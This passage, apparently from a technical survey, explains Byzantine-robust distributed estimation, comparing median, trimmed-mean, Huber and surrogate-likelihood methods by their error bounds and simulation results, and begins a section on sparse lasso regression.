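The coordinate-wise median has an advantage when machines are only partly wrong. Suppose each of three coefficients is wrong on a different 30% of the machines. The coordinate-wise median still works, because each coefficient is right on 70% of the machines. But only 10% of the machines have all three right, so guarantees that need a majority of fully correct reports no longer apply. *Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models under partial corruptions* (2026) addresses the same problem for models of populations that are mixtures of several groups. An earlier method for these models looks for a tight cluster containing more than half of the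 local estimates, but such a cluster may not exist if different machines get different groups wrong.

A robust M-estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. To estimate a single parameter, the server chooses the value z that minimises the sum of ρ(θ̂ᵢ − z) over the machines, where ρ is the Huber loss from the previous section, applied to local estimates instead of observations. A very small threshold gives the median and a very large one gives the mean. The usual threshold of 1.345 is now measured in standard errors of the local estimates.

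The server needs the local standard error to set the threshold. Minsker and Strawn suggest estimating it from the reports, as the median distance of the reports from their median, divided by 0.6745. Ten corrupted, very high reports shift the Huber estimate by 0.0018 if the server knows the local standard error. If the server estimates it instead, these reports inflate the threshold by about 14%, and the shift is 0.0020.

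The table compares the rules for one parameter, with 100 machines and normal reports.

| Rule | Corrupted share it tolerates | Extra variance, all honest | Shift, ten very high reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | none | 0% | unlimited |
| Median (also the geometric median) | below 1/2 | 57% | 0.0014 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.1 | up to 0.1 | 6% | 0.0021 |
| Huber, threshold 1.345 | below 1/2 | 5% | 0.0018 to 0.0020 |

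In one dimension, very high reports are the worst case for all these rules, because raising a report never lowers the result. The total error also includes random variation, so the best rule depends on how many machines are corrupted. The root mean squared errors below use a known local standard error for the Huber estimate.

| Corrupted machines out of 100 | Median | Trimmed mean, β = 0.1 | Huber |
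| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 0.0019 | 0.0024 | 0.0021 |

With 100 machines, the median is therefore worth its loss of precision only if more than about five are corrupted. With 10,000 machines, random variation is so small that the median is slightly better than the trimmed mean even when only 1% are corrupted.

### The first guarantees: as accurate as one machine

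The early theory promised much less than these calculations. Feng, Xu and Mannor (2014), in *Distributed Robust Learning*, analysed the geometric median of local estimates. They start from a known geometric fact. Suppose that more than a share 1 − γ of the reports lie within a distance r of the true parameter θ*, where γ is below one half, and that the others can be anywhere. Then the geometric median lies within

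r × (1 − γ)/√(1 − 2γ)

of θ*.

The bound follows from a balance of directions. At the geometric median, the arrows of length 1 that point towards the reports add up to zero. Seen from a point at a distance D from θ*, with D larger than r, the reports close to θ* all lie in nearly the same direction. Each of their arrows reaches at least √(1 − r²/D²) towards θ*. The remaining arrows can pull back by at most 1 each, so balance requires

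(1 − γ) × √(1 − r²/D²) ≤ γ,

and solving for D gives the bound.

The factor in front of r is only 1.03 for γ = 0.2 and 1.34 for γ = 0.4. The bound is weak because r has to be large enough to cover most of the honest reports, which makes it about as large as a local standard error. In the standard example with α = 0.1, the best choice of γ gives a bound of about 0.013, which is nine times the actual shift of the median and slightly more than the standard error of a single machine. Adding machines makes the bound more likely to hold but doesn't make it smaller. As Yin and colleagues point out, the guarantee remains of order 1/√n even when no machine is corrupted.

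Feng and colleagues also considered bad observations. Suppose each machine uses a robust method that tolerates a share λ of outliers in its own data. If outliers make up no more than λ/2 of all the data, at least half of the machines have a share of λ or less, however an adversary distributes them. Taking the geometric median of the machines' estimates then limits the error. Averaging guarantees this only up to a share of λ/m, where m is the number of machines, because all the outliers could be on one machine. With 100 machines and λ = 0.4, the tolerated share is 20% for the geometric median and 0.4% for the average.

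### Normal approximation gives a better bound

Minsker and Strawn showed that the median is usually far more accurate than this. Their argument relies on local estimates being approximately normal in large samples. A normal distribution is symmetric, so about half of the local estimates should fall on each side of θ*, and the median of many local estimates should be close to θ*.

The size of the error follows from counting. Let s be the local standard error. The median exceeds θ* by more than t only if at least half of the local estimates do. Each does so with probability

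1/2 − 0.4 × t/s

for small t. The share of m independent estimates above the line varies by about 1/(2√m) from sample to sample. It can easily reach one half by chance only if 0.4 × t/s is no larger than that, which gives t ≈ 1.25 × s/√m. Since s is of order 1/√n, the error is of order 1/√N, like that of the pooled estimate.

Corruption adds one term to this count. If a share α of the reports are corrupted and very high, the reports below the median are all honest, so more than half of the honest reports must lie below it. This raises the median by about 1.25 × αs/(1 − α), which is 0.14 local standard errors for α = 0.1, as before.

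Real local estimates are only approximately normal. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the probability that a local mean lies above a given line differs from the normal probability by at most 0.4748κ/√n. Here κ is the average cubed distance of an observation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation σ. This leads to the full bound for a mean. With probability at least 1 − 4e^(−2u), the error of the median is at most

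σ × [1.43κ/n + 3√(u/N)],

provided that 0.4748κ/√n + √(u/m) is no more than 0.33. In the standard example with normal data, the bound is 0.0047 at a probability of 95%. The actual figure is about 0.0025, so the bound is less than a factor of two too high.

The result also covers maximum likelihood estimates of one parameter, under smoothness conditions, and machines with different amounts of data. When the amounts differ, the more precise machines largely determine the median's error. Suppose 50 machines hold 10,000 observations each and another 50 hold 100 each. The unweighted average of their means has a standard error of 0.0071, while their median has one of 0.0023. A correctly weighted average would reduce this to 0.0014, but it needs reliable weights.

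### Skewness and the 1/n term

The term of order 1/n in the bound comes from asymmetry. Skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by σ³, is zero for a symmetric distribution and 2 for the exponential. Averaging n observations divides the skewness by √n. For a slightly skewed distribution, the median lies below the mean by about one-sixth of the skewness, in units of the standard deviation. Since the standard deviation of a local mean is σ/√n, the median of many local means is too low by about

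σ × skewness / (6n).

For exponential waiting times with a mean of one minute, this bias is 1/(3n), and adding machines doesn't reduce it. Minsker (2019), in the published version of the joint paper with Strawn, uses this example to prove that the 1/n term is in general unavoidable for the median. If the skewness is zero and some further conditions hold, the term falls faster than 1/n. In simulations by Minsker and Strawn with a heavily skewed distribution, the error of the median hardly changed as the number of groups grew to about √N, then rose because of this bias.

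For the exponential rate, each local estimate is 1 divided by the local mean. The median of these estimates is too high by about 1/(3n), and their average is too high by 1/n, so with many machines the median is more accurate even when no machine is corrupted. With 10,000 machines and 100 waits on each, the median's root mean squared error is 0.0036, compared with 0.0102 for the average. For the mean wait, the median is the worse choice because the average of local means is unbiased.

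The same bias matters to an analyst who has all the data in one place and splits them into blocks for robustness. The median of the block means is known as the median of means. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, studied how accurate it can be when an adversary alters a share ε of the observations. With b observations per block, these can spoil up to a share εb of the blocks. For light-tailed but skewed data, the error is of order

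ε√b + 1/b,

where the first term is the effect of the spoiled blocks and the second is the bias from skewness. The best block size is of order ε^(−2/3), which gives an error of order ε^(2/3). The trimmed mean achieves ε√log(1/ε), which is smaller. For ε = 0.001 the two rates are 0.01 and 0.0026, leaving out constants.

For symmetric distributions the 1/b term disappears, and the median of means achieves the best possible rate, ε. De Juan and Mazuelas also proved that its rate is the best possible when the distribution is assumed only to have finite variance. In a distributed system, the division of data among machines determines the blocks, so the server cannot choose b to balance the two terms.

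### A guarantee for one round with corrupted machines

Yin and colleagues combined the normal approximation with arbitrary corruption. In their one-round algorithm, each honest machine sends the minimum of its own loss, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median. They proved that, up to constants and logarithms, the error is at most

α/√n + 1/√N + 1/n.

The first two terms depend on α, n and N in the same way as the lower bound from the previous section. The third term is the bias from skewness, which is at most 1/√N if each machine has at least as many observations as there are machines.

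The theorem covers only quadratic losses, such as least squares. With a quadratic loss, the local estimate is an explicit function of averages over the machine's data, so the normal approximation applies to it directly. For other losses, the algorithm works the same way but without this guarantee.

The theorem also needs many machines. One of its conditions is that

α + √[log(Nd)/(2m(1 − α))]

must be below one half, with some room to spare. For one parameter and a million observations, this requires at least 28 machines even if none is corrupted. In the standard example with α = 0.1, the condition holds, but the bound with its constants is nearly 0.02, about ten times the actual root mean squared error. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the error changes with α, n and m, but not for computing a margin of error.

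### Guarantees for many rounds

The same paper applies robust rules to gradient descent. In each round, the machines send their gradients at the current estimate, and the server combines them with the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean before taking a step. This takes many more rounds. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, the theorem guarantees that each round reduces the remaining distance by about 1%, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 460 rounds.

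In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, the server instead divides the machines into batches, averages the gradients in each batch and takes the geometric median of the batch averages. One corrupted machine can spoil its batch, so there must be more than twice as many batches as corrupted machines. With ten corrupted machines out of 100, the largest possible batch size is four.

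The table compares the guarantees for losses with a minimum curvature, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters.

| Rule for the gradients | Guaranteed error | Needs an upper limit on α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | α/√n + 1/√N + 1/n | no |
| Trimmed mean | β/√n + 1/√N | yes, β ≥ α |
| Geometric median of batch averages | √α/√n + 1/√N | yes, to choose the batches |

With 1% corruption, √α is 0.1, so the corruption term for the batches is ten times larger than for the median. The trimmed mean has no separate 1/n term, so its guarantee is better when each machine has few observations, but it requires gradients with light tails, while the median requires only limited skewness. The median can be used without knowing α. An analyst who can put an upper bound on α, and whose machines each have little data, has reason to prefer the trimmed mean.

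The number of parameters changes this comparison. In a regression with d coefficients, the corruption term typically grows like √d for the median and like d for the trimmed mean. The lower bound's corruption term does not grow with d, and Yin and colleagues left the best dependence on d open.

For quadratic losses, the one-round algorithm has the same rate in α, n and m as median-based gradient descent and uses a tiny fraction of the communication. For other losses, gradient descent is the only one of the two with a proven rate, and it needs more rounds.

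### Tests on handwritten digits

Yin and colleagues tested these methods in 2018 on the MNIST digits, with 60,000 training images divided equally among the machines. In the one-round test, the corrupted machine trained on random labels. In the many-round tests, corrupted machines replaced each label y with 9 − y. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Test | Machines (corrupted) | Mean, none corrupted | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
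| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One round, logistic regression | 10 (1) | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | not tested |
| Many rounds, logistic regression | 40 (2) | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Many rounds, convolutional network | 10 (1) | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

The robust rules helped in every test. With 40 machines, the median recovered over 90% of the lost accuracy. With ten machines, it recovered about two-thirds in the one-round test and less in the network test, where the trimmed mean did better. The trimmed mean may have done better there because it still averaged eight of the ten gradients, whereas a median of ten values is imprecise. The 0.3-point gap between the two rules with 40 machines is too small to mean much.

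The one-round result is encouraging because no theorem covers it. The logistic loss isn't quadratic, and ten machines are too few to meet the theorem's conditions. But wrong labels are a milder form of corruption than messages that an adversary designs to do harm. The tests also don't show how much accuracy the median loses when no machine is corrupted, because the clean runs used only the mean.

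### Recovering the lost precision

The median ignores how far each report is from the centre. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference*, recover most of this information. When reports are normally distributed, the values that 10% and 90% of them fall below are equally far from the mean, so the midpoint of these two values also estimates the mean. The same is true of other symmetric pairs, and combining many such midpoints gives a more precise estimate than the median alone.

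Averaging such pairs directly would sacrifice robustness. With six equally spaced levels, the highest is the value that 6/7 of the reports fall below. If a sixth of the machines send huge values, this level is itself huge and so is the average. Tu and colleagues therefore start from the median and take a single Newton step towards the combined estimate. The step only counts how many reports lie below each of K levels around the median. When K is large, the result is approximately

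median + 2√π × s × the average over machines of [Φ((θ̂ᵢ − median)/s) − ½],

where s is the local standard error and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The function Φ turns each report into a score between 0 and 1. A report moderately above the median gets a higher score than one just above it, so distance counts again. But even an infinite report gets a score of only 1, so no machine can add more than about 1.8 × s/m to the estimate through this step.

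For normal reports, the variance approaches π/3 ≈ 1.05 times that of the mean as K grows, compared with 1.57 for the median. Five levels give more than 90% of the precision of the mean. The calculation takes time proportional to m, as finding the median does, and tolerates any share of corrupted machines below one half. The error bound has the same α/√n and 1/√N terms as the bound for the median. If the data have four finite moments, it also has a 1/n term and a term that is negligible when there are many machines.

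The gain in precision makes the estimate somewhat more sensitive to corrupted reports. In the standard example with ten very high reports, it is 0.0018 from the truth with K = 10 and 0.0019 with very large K, compared with 0.0014 for the median. Its variance and shift are both close to those of the Huber estimate.

Tu and colleagues ran simulations with 101 machines of 1,000 normal observations each. Without corruption, the average error for a single mean was 0.0030 with the median and 0.0025 with their estimator. With 15% of the machines corrupted, it was 0.0035 with the median and 0.0032 with their estimator. The corrupted machines sent random values centred on zero, which fall about equally often on both sides of the true mean and largely cancel. The simulations therefore don't test corruption that pushes in one direction, where the median is harder to move.

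The method needs the local standard error, which Tu and colleagues compute from the data of one machine they assume is honest. They also apply the estimator to gradients in a multi-round method.

### Combining whole vectors, with confidence intervals

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On Robust Aggregation for Distributed Data*, extend one-round robust combination from local means to local M-estimates, such as logistic regression estimates, and no longer need to know an honest machine in advance. They start from the fact that the errors of different coefficients on one machine are usually correlated, which coordinate-wise rules ignore.

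Let Σ be the large-sample covariance matrix from the section on averaging, so that a local estimate from nᵢ observations has a covariance of about Σ/nᵢ. The server looks for the θ at which

the sum over machines of √nᵢ × ψ(√nᵢ × Σ^(−1/2)(θ̂ᵢ − θ)) = 0.

Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) turns the errors of an honest machine into approximately independent standard normal values. The function ψ then limits each value to the range from −c to c. Without this limit, the solution is the average of the local estimates weighted by sample size. With c = 1.345, the estimate has 95% of the precision of that average when no machine is corrupted. The data don't have to be normal as long as the local estimates approximately are.

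The server must also estimate Σ from reports that may be corrupted. Each machine sends its own estimate, and the server takes the geometric median of these matrices. The geometric median is a valid covariance matrix whenever all the reported matrices are, because it is a weighted average of them with no negative weights. A coordinate-wise median may be invalid, for instance by implying a negative variance for some combination of coefficients. If a machine sends an invalid matrix, the message must be corrupted, and the server can replace it with the nearest valid matrix.

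Li and colleagues proved that the combined estimate is approximately normal in large samples, centred on the true parameter with covariance Σ/(0.95N) for c = 1.345. The resulting confidence intervals are about 3% wider than the pooled ones. As with plain averaging, the proof requires n²/N to grow without bound, because a robust rule doesn't in general remove the bias of order 1/n in the local estimates. The number of corrupted machines must also be small relative to √m.

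The second condition matters in practice. In the standard example, where √m is 10, one very high report moves the Huber estimate by only 0.16 pooled standard errors, and the 95% interval still covers the truth about 95% of the time. With ten such reports, coverage falls to about 57%. The estimate is still reasonable, but the interval does not account for corruption.

The simulations used logistic regressions with two coefficients, 60 to 100 machines and at least 5,000 observations on each machine. Without corruption, the robust estimate had between 94.5% and 96.5% of the precision of the weighted average, and its intervals contained the true value between 93.9% and 95.9% of the time. The results were similar when two or three machines reported minus one million for both coefficients, though this corruption made the weighted average useless. These tests had few enough corrupted machines to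 stay well within the conditions of the theorem.

The server can also use the robust estimate to look for corrupted machines. It measures each report's distance from that estimate, relative to Σ, and flags any report beyond the distance within which 95% of honest reports should fall. Measuring from the plain average can fail, because a very wrong report pulls the average towards itself and so looks less unusual. Li and colleagues suggest checking a flagged machine's data, hardware and connection, and whether someone altered its report on purpose to protect privacy.

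A flag is weak evidence of corruption, however, because about 5% of honest machines get one by chance. The test also misses most of the subtle messages that produce the unavoidable error. With one parameter, it flags reports more than 1.96 local standard errors from the estimate, and with α = 0.1 only about 15% of those subtle messages are that far away.

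## Making the few-round methods robust

Robust one-round rules limit the harm from corrupted machines, but most keep part of the bias in the local estimates. The surrogate likelihood removes that bias in a few rounds but isn't robust. Several methods combine the two by applying a robust rule to the gradients.

### A robust gradient in the surrogate loss

In the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, machine 1 also acts as the server. It starts from some estimate θ₀, and each round has four steps:

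1. Machine 1 broadcasts the current estimate θₜ.
2. Every other machine returns the gradient of its own loss at θₜ, which is d numbers. Corrupted machines return anything they like.
3. Machine 1 adds its own gradient to the list and takes the median or the trimmed mean of each coordinate. Call the result hₜ.
4. Machine 1 minimises F₁(θ) − ⟨θ, ∇F₁(θₜ) − hₜ⟩ and uses the solution as θₜ₊₁.

If hₜ were the average gradient, this would be the original surrogate method.

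In the one-covariate example, with 10,000 machines and 100 observations on each, averaging left a final error of 0.0100 when a tenth of the machines sent slopes one standard error too low. The median leaves 0.0089, which is hardly better, because slopes that are only slightly too low look like those from uncorrupted machines. But corrupted slopes can move the median by at most 0.014, however low they are. An estimate that starts 0.1 away from the pooled estimate is then 0.025 away after one round, 0.015 after two and 0.014 after three, and it stays there.

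Leaving out constants and logarithms, Zhou and colleagues proved that the error after enough rounds is at most

(α + √(d/m))/√n + 1/n for the median, and

d(α + 1/√m)/√n for the trimmed mean, if β is proportional to α and no smaller.

Gradient descent with the same rules has similar guarantees but can take hundreds of rounds. In a well-conditioned regression, each round of the few-round methods multiplies the remaining distance by a factor of order √(d/n).

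The α term in the median's rate has no factor of d, which is too optimistic because the corruption error typically grows like √d. The theorem's condition on α also requires many machines, more than 10,000 for 100 coefficients and α = 0.2.

### Poor starts and small samples

To guard against a poor starting point or a small n, Zhou and colleagues' second algorithm adds the proximal term from CEASE, (a/2)‖θ − θₜ‖², to step 4. They recommend making a proportional to d/n. For linear regression, they proved that the algorithm then converges steadily even when n is not much larger than d, at a speed that doesn't depend on the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature.

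The proximal term also protects against some errors in machine 1's data. In the earlier example where machine 1 recorded its covariate at half its true size, each round multiplied the gap by −3. With a = 0.5, the factor is −0.33, so the iterations converge.

Zhou and colleagues tested both algorithms on logistic regressions with 100 predictors and 18,000 observations, split across 20, 40 or 60 machines. A fifth of the machines were corrupted, and β was 0.2. Over 50 repetitions, the versions that averaged the gradients never converged. Both robust rules almost converged after two rounds, whether they started from zero or from machine 1's local estimate. The proximal version was more stable, especially with many machines.

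They also trained a spam filter on the email dataset that Fan and colleagues had used. They used 20, 30 or 40 machines, with 180, 120 or 90 emails each, respectively, and again corrupted a fifth of the machines. The robust versions had low test errors, while the averaging versions failed.

These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because Zhou and colleagues don't specify what the corrupted machines sent. It is also surprising that the version without a proximal term worked with so few emails per machine, since Fan and colleagues saw the single-machine surrogate fail at 360 and 180 emails per machine even without corruption. The solver may be one reason. In their simulations, Zhou and colleagues minimised the surrogate by stochastic gradient descent, and stopping such a solver early keeps the estimate near its starting point, much as a proximal term does.

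### A more precise rule for the gradients

Tu and colleagues replace the median in step 3 with their more precise one-round rule, which counts how many values lie below each of K levels. Machine 1 supplies the starting estimate, the curvature and the standard deviation of each gradient coordinate. Each of the other machines still sends d numbers per round.

Leaving out logarithms and a smaller term, the error after t rounds is at most of the order of

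√d × (α + 1/√m)/√n + r × (d/√n)ᵗ,

where r is the error of the starting estimate. The theory assumes that m is small relative to n, so there is no separate 1/n term. For a fixed number of coefficients, the number of rounds needed grows only like log m/log n. The loss itself need not have a second derivative everywhere, as long as the expected loss does, so the theory covers the Huber loss.

Tu and colleagues simulated linear regressions with 30 correlated predictors on 101 machines, each with 1,000 observations. Machine 1 was honest. The table gives the average error of the whole coefficient vector over 500 repetitions.

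| What the corrupted machines sent | Share corrupted | Median | Tu and colleagues' rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing wrong | 0 | 0.0319 | 0.0231 |
| Large random numbers | 15% | 0.0398 | 0.0351 |
| Their gradient times −10¹⁰ | 15% | 0.0449 | 0.0396 |
| Their gradient with five signs flipped | 15% | 0.0343 | 0.0250 |

The algorithm stopped after four to eight rounds, and ten rounds were no better than five. This is better than the theoretical guarantee, because with d = 30 and n = 1,000 the factor d/√n is 0.95, and the omitted logarithm raises it above 1.

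Least squares on all the data has an error of about 0.022. The median's error is 45% larger, so its variance is about twice as large, whereas a median of independent normal values has only 57% more variance than their mean. The extra variance comes from the correlated predictors. Taking the median of each gradient coordinate separately weakens the correlations between coordinates, and multiplying by the inverse Hessian then magnifies the mismatch.

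The three attacks are milder than they look because honest gradients scatter around zero near the solution. Flipped or rescaled gradients do too, so their effects largely cancel. If ten corrupted machines instead send huge positive values for every odd-numbered coefficient and huge negative values for every even-numbered one, the calculated systematic error for this design is about 0.07 with the median and 0.09 with the more precise rule, which reverses their ranking.

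Their logistic regressions also test a more consistent attack, in which the corrupted machines compute their gradients from flipped labels. With balanced classes, the more precise rule had an error of 0.050 without corruption and 0.070 with 15% of machines corrupted. The median's error rose from 0.070 to 0.083, so its disadvantage shrank from 0.020 to 0.013.

### Confidence intervals

Tu and colleagues also proved that, after enough rounds, their estimate has a limiting normal distribution centred on the true parameter. They describe this as the first such result for distributed learning with Byzantine machines. The covariance matrix is

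Γ = V⁻¹CV⁻¹,

where V is the Hessian of the expected loss, as before, and C is the large-sample covariance of the robustly combined gradient. Its diagonal entries are about 1.05 times those of the ordinary gradient covariance when K is large. A 95% interval for coefficient j is θ̂ⱼ ± 1.96 × √(Γⱼⱼ/N).

The theorem requires the number of corrupted machines to be small relative to √(m/d). With 10,000 machines and ten coefficients, √(m/d) is 32. In the simulations above it is 1.8, so even one corrupted machine is hardly small by comparison. Under the attack with alternating signs, most coefficient estimates would be off by about four standard errors, and their intervals would almost never contain the true value. Tu and colleagues' simulations measured errors but not coverage.

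### One Newton step with robust Hessians

*Byzantine-robust distributed one-step estimation* (Wang, Zhu and Zhu, 2023) applies a similar idea to Huang and Huo's two-round method. In the first round, the server uses the rule based on K levels, instead of averaging, to combine the local estimates. In the second, it uses the same rule to combine each entry of the gradients and Hessians, then takes the Newton step.

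Each machine sends as many numbers as in the original method, 2d + d(d + 1)/2 in total. If α is small relative to 1/√m and each machine has enough data, the error is of order √(d/N), the same as for the pooled estimate. The resulting estimate also has a limiting normal distribution. The proof of this requires N to grow faster than about d^3.5, while Wang and colleagues calculate that Tu and colleagues' theorem needs about d^5.

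They compared the methods on logistic regressions with 30 coefficients. The corrupted machines multiplied every message by −3. These are the average errors for 101 machines with 10% corrupted:

| Observations per machine | Average of local estimates | Ordinary one-step | Robust one-step | Tu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.247 | 0.237 | 0.168 | did not converge |
| 300 | 0.232 | 0.190 | 0.131 | 0.533 |
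| 500 | 0.226 | 0.146 | 0.101 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.229 | 0.105 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

The two robust methods are about equally accurate when each machine has enough data. The surrogate method fails at seven observations per coefficient, is unreliable at ten and works at 17, consistent with the rough limit of 12 for least squares. That limit is too low for some other models. In Poisson regressions with 500 observations per machine and no corruption, the surrogate method had an error of 0.37, compared with 0.026 for the robust one-step estimator. The curvature of a Poisson model depends exponentially on the predictors, so it varies much more between machines.

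A test on handwritten digits had a similar result. The task was to tell eights from nines using 26 pixels, but a fifth of the machines had pixel values from images of the digits zero and one instead. With 30 machines holding 396 images each, the robust one-step estimator classified 87.0% of test images correctly and plain averaging 74.4%. Tu and colleagues' method reached 63.5%, and only 80.5% even without corruption. With ten machines holding 1,188 images each, their method reached 87.2% despite the corruption.

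The Hessians are again the obstacle when d is large. Wang, Zhu and Zhu (2024), in *Distributed quasi-Newton robust estimation under differential privacy*, replace them with an approximation built from changes in the gradient, so each machine sends only five vectors, or 500 numbers for 100 coefficients. Their method also adds random noise to every message to limit what anyone can learn about a single observation. Sending fewer numbers reduces the noise needed for the same level of privacy. The noise is normally distributed so that the local messages stay approximately normal, as the robust rule requires.

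### What depends on machine 1

Both surrogate methods assume that machine 1 is honest and has good data. If it follows the algorithm but has bad data, the consequences depend on the method. In Zhou and colleagues' version, machine 1's data mainly affect whether and how fast the iterations converge, because its gradient is only one of many in the median.

In Tu and colleagues' version, machine 1 also sets the scale used to judge the other gradients. If that scale is ten times too large and a tenth of the machines are corrupted, those machines can move each combined coordinate by about 1.7 local standard errors instead of 0.2.

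Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the central machine has bad data. In one experiment, 10% of 101 machines, including the central one, recorded their predictors at ten times the true size. With 1,000 observations per machine, Tu and colleagues' method had an error of 0.44. The local estimate on such a machine is about a tenth of the true coefficients, which is an error of 0.52. The machine also exaggerates the curvature, which makes every later step too short.

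A second version of the robust one-step estimator had an error of only 0.059. In this version, the machines also send estimates of the variance of each entry, and the central machine uses the medians of these estimates instead of its own data. This doubles the communication. The second version protects against bad or missing data on the central machine, but not against a hostile central machine, because that machine still computes the final estimate.

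A user who wants to keep the smaller messages of the surrogate methods can give the server trusted data. A company might check a random sample by hand, and a hospital network might let a member hospital with carefully reviewed records do the central computation. The simulations suggest that about 30 observations per coefficient is a safer target than 12. The trusted data should also come from the same distribution as the rest.

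If the server is honest but has no data, it can repeat the procedure with several machines and compare the answers. In each run, the server computes the robust gradient itself and asks a randomly chosen machine to solve the surrogate problem. That machine may return a false solution, but the server can check it by collecting gradients at the returned point, because the combined gradient should be close to zero at the right answer. With the median or trimmed mean, runs using different honest machines should end at nearly the same point, even if the machines' local losses have different curvatures.

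The server can run the procedure from three machines in parallel and keep the answer with the smallest combined gradient. This triples the communication but adds only one round. If a fifth of the machines are corrupted, the chance that all three chosen machines are corrupted is below 1%. Corrupted machines can also report false values when the server compares the answers, but their effect is limited. In the one-covariate example with 10% corruption, they can shift the median slope by at most 0.014 at each candidate answer, so a false answer can be chosen only if it is within about 0.028 of the pooled estimate. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Tu and colleagues tested such a procedure, so its practical value is uncertain.

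### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods, with the median of local estimates as the one-round baseline. The rates leave out constants and logarithms, and the median's corruption term typically grows like √d even where the formula doesn't show it. All the methods need an honest server.

| Method | Rounds | Numbers sent by each machine | Error rate | Losses covered by the theory | Need to know α? | Trust in one machine's data? |
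| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of local estimates | 1 | d | α/√n + 1/√N + 1/n | quadratic | no | no |
| Surrogate with median (Zhou and colleagues) | a few | d per round | (α + √(d/m))/√n + 1/n | convex, twice differentiable | no | yes |
| Surrogate with trimmed mean (Zhou and colleagues) | a few | d per round | d(α + 1/√m)/√n | the same, with light-tailed gradients | upper limit | yes |
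| Surrogate with K levels (Tu and colleagues) | a few | d per round | √d(α + 1/√m)/√n | convex with light-tailed gradients, including Huber | no | yes |
| Robust one-step (Wang and colleagues) | 2 | 2d + d(d + 1)/2 | √(d/N) if α is small relative to 1/√m | convex, twice differentiable | no | yes |
| Robust one-step, second version (Wang and colleagues) | 2 | twice as many | the same | the same | no | no |

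When a model has a few dozen coefficients, the second version of the one-step estimator is the safest choice, because it needs only two rounds and doesn't depend on any one machine's data. With thousands of coefficients, the surrogate methods are more practical, preferably with a proximal term. Researchers are also extending robust estimation to other models, such as classification into more than two classes in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026).

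### When extra rounds pay

Extra rounds reduce the bias of the local estimates but not the error from corrupted machines, so their value depends on which is larger. The table shows how much bias they remove when estimating an exponential rate. It gives the approximate bias with 10,000 honest machines and 100 waiting times on each, when the standard error is about 0.001.

| Rule | One round, applied to estimates | Several rounds, applied to gradients |
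| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.0101 | 0.0000 |
| Median | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.1 | 0.0063 | 0.0019 |
| Tu and colleagues' rule, large K | 0.0067 | 0.0017 |

For any convex loss with one parameter, using extra rounds to find where the median of the machines' slopes is zero gives the same answer as taking the median of their local estimates in one round. A machine's loss slopes downwards at θ exactly when its local estimate is above θ. The median slope is therefore zero at the median of the local estimates, where half of them lie on each side.

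With several coefficients, this equivalence no longer holds, and the potential gain is larger. In Wang and colleagues' theory, the one-round starting estimate reaches the pooled rate only if n is large relative to d²m. After the Newton step, n needs to be large only relative to d² and m√d. With 30 coefficients and 100 machines, d²m is 90,000, while d² is 900 and m√d is about 548.

The error from corruption can easily outweigh these gains. In the exponential example, the extra rounds remove a bias of 0.004 to 0.005 from the trimmed mean and from Tu and colleagues' rule, but the unavoidable error is about 0.004 when 3% of the machines are corrupted and 0.014 when 10% are. With 100 machines and 10,000 waits on each, the bias is at most 0.0001, while the unavoidable error at 10% corruption is 0.0014. A robust one-round estimate is good enough in that case. Extra rounds are most useful when many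 machines hold little data each, the model has many coefficients, and only a few machines are corrupted.

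## Sparse models with many coefficients

Some models have more coefficients than any machine has observations. For example, a geneticist may measure thousands of genes in a few hundred patients and expect only a handful to affect a disease. When d is larger than n, local least squares has no unique solution. Estimation is still possible if the model is sparse, meaning that only s of the d coefficients are nonzero and s is much smaller than n.

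### The lasso and its bias

The lasso is the standard method for sparse regression. It minimises

(1/(2n)) × the sum of squared errors + λ × (|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|).

A coefficient stays at exactly zero unless the average product of its predictor and the residuals would exceed λ in size. The penalty λ should therefore be just above the largest average product that chance produces. With d predictors scaled to mean square 1 and noise of standard deviation σ, this is about σ√(2 log d/n). The mean squared error is then of order s log d/n. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Communication-efficient sparse regression*, compare this with s/n, the error if the analyst knew in advance which s coefficients are nonzero. The error without that knowledge is larger by only a factor of log d.

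The penalty also shrinks the large coefficients towards zero, by about λ each if the relevant predictors are nearly uncorrelated. Suppose d = 1,000, σ = 1 and each of 100 machines has 400 observations. Then λ is 0.19, and every machine estimates a true coefficient of 1 as about 0.81. Averaging reduces the random error from 0.05 to 0.005 but leaves the shrinkage of 0.19. A lasso fitted to the pooled data could use a λ of 0.019, which would make the shrinkage ten times smaller.

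Averaging also destroys sparsity, because each machine selects different irrelevant predictors by chance. In one simulation by Wang, Zhang and Li, a machine with 200 observations and 500 coefficients selected ten irrelevant predictors on average. If 50 machines each picked ten at random from the 490 irrelevant ones, the average would have more than 300 wrong nonzero coefficients.

### Correct, average, then threshold

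Lee and colleagues remove most of the shrinkage before averaging. Machine i computes its lasso estimate θ̂ᵢ and sends the debiased lasso estimate

θ̂ᵢ + (1/n) × WᵢXᵢᵀ(yᵢ − Xᵢθ̂ᵢ),

where Xᵢ contains its predictors, yᵢ its outcomes, and Wᵢ is an approximate inverse of the d × d matrix Σ̂ᵢ = XᵢᵀXᵢ/n. This is a Newton step on the squared-error loss without the penalty. At the lasso solution, the average product of a selected predictor and the residuals is exactly λ or −λ. With uncorrelated predictors, the step therefore adds back what the penalty took away, and 0.81 becomes 1 again.

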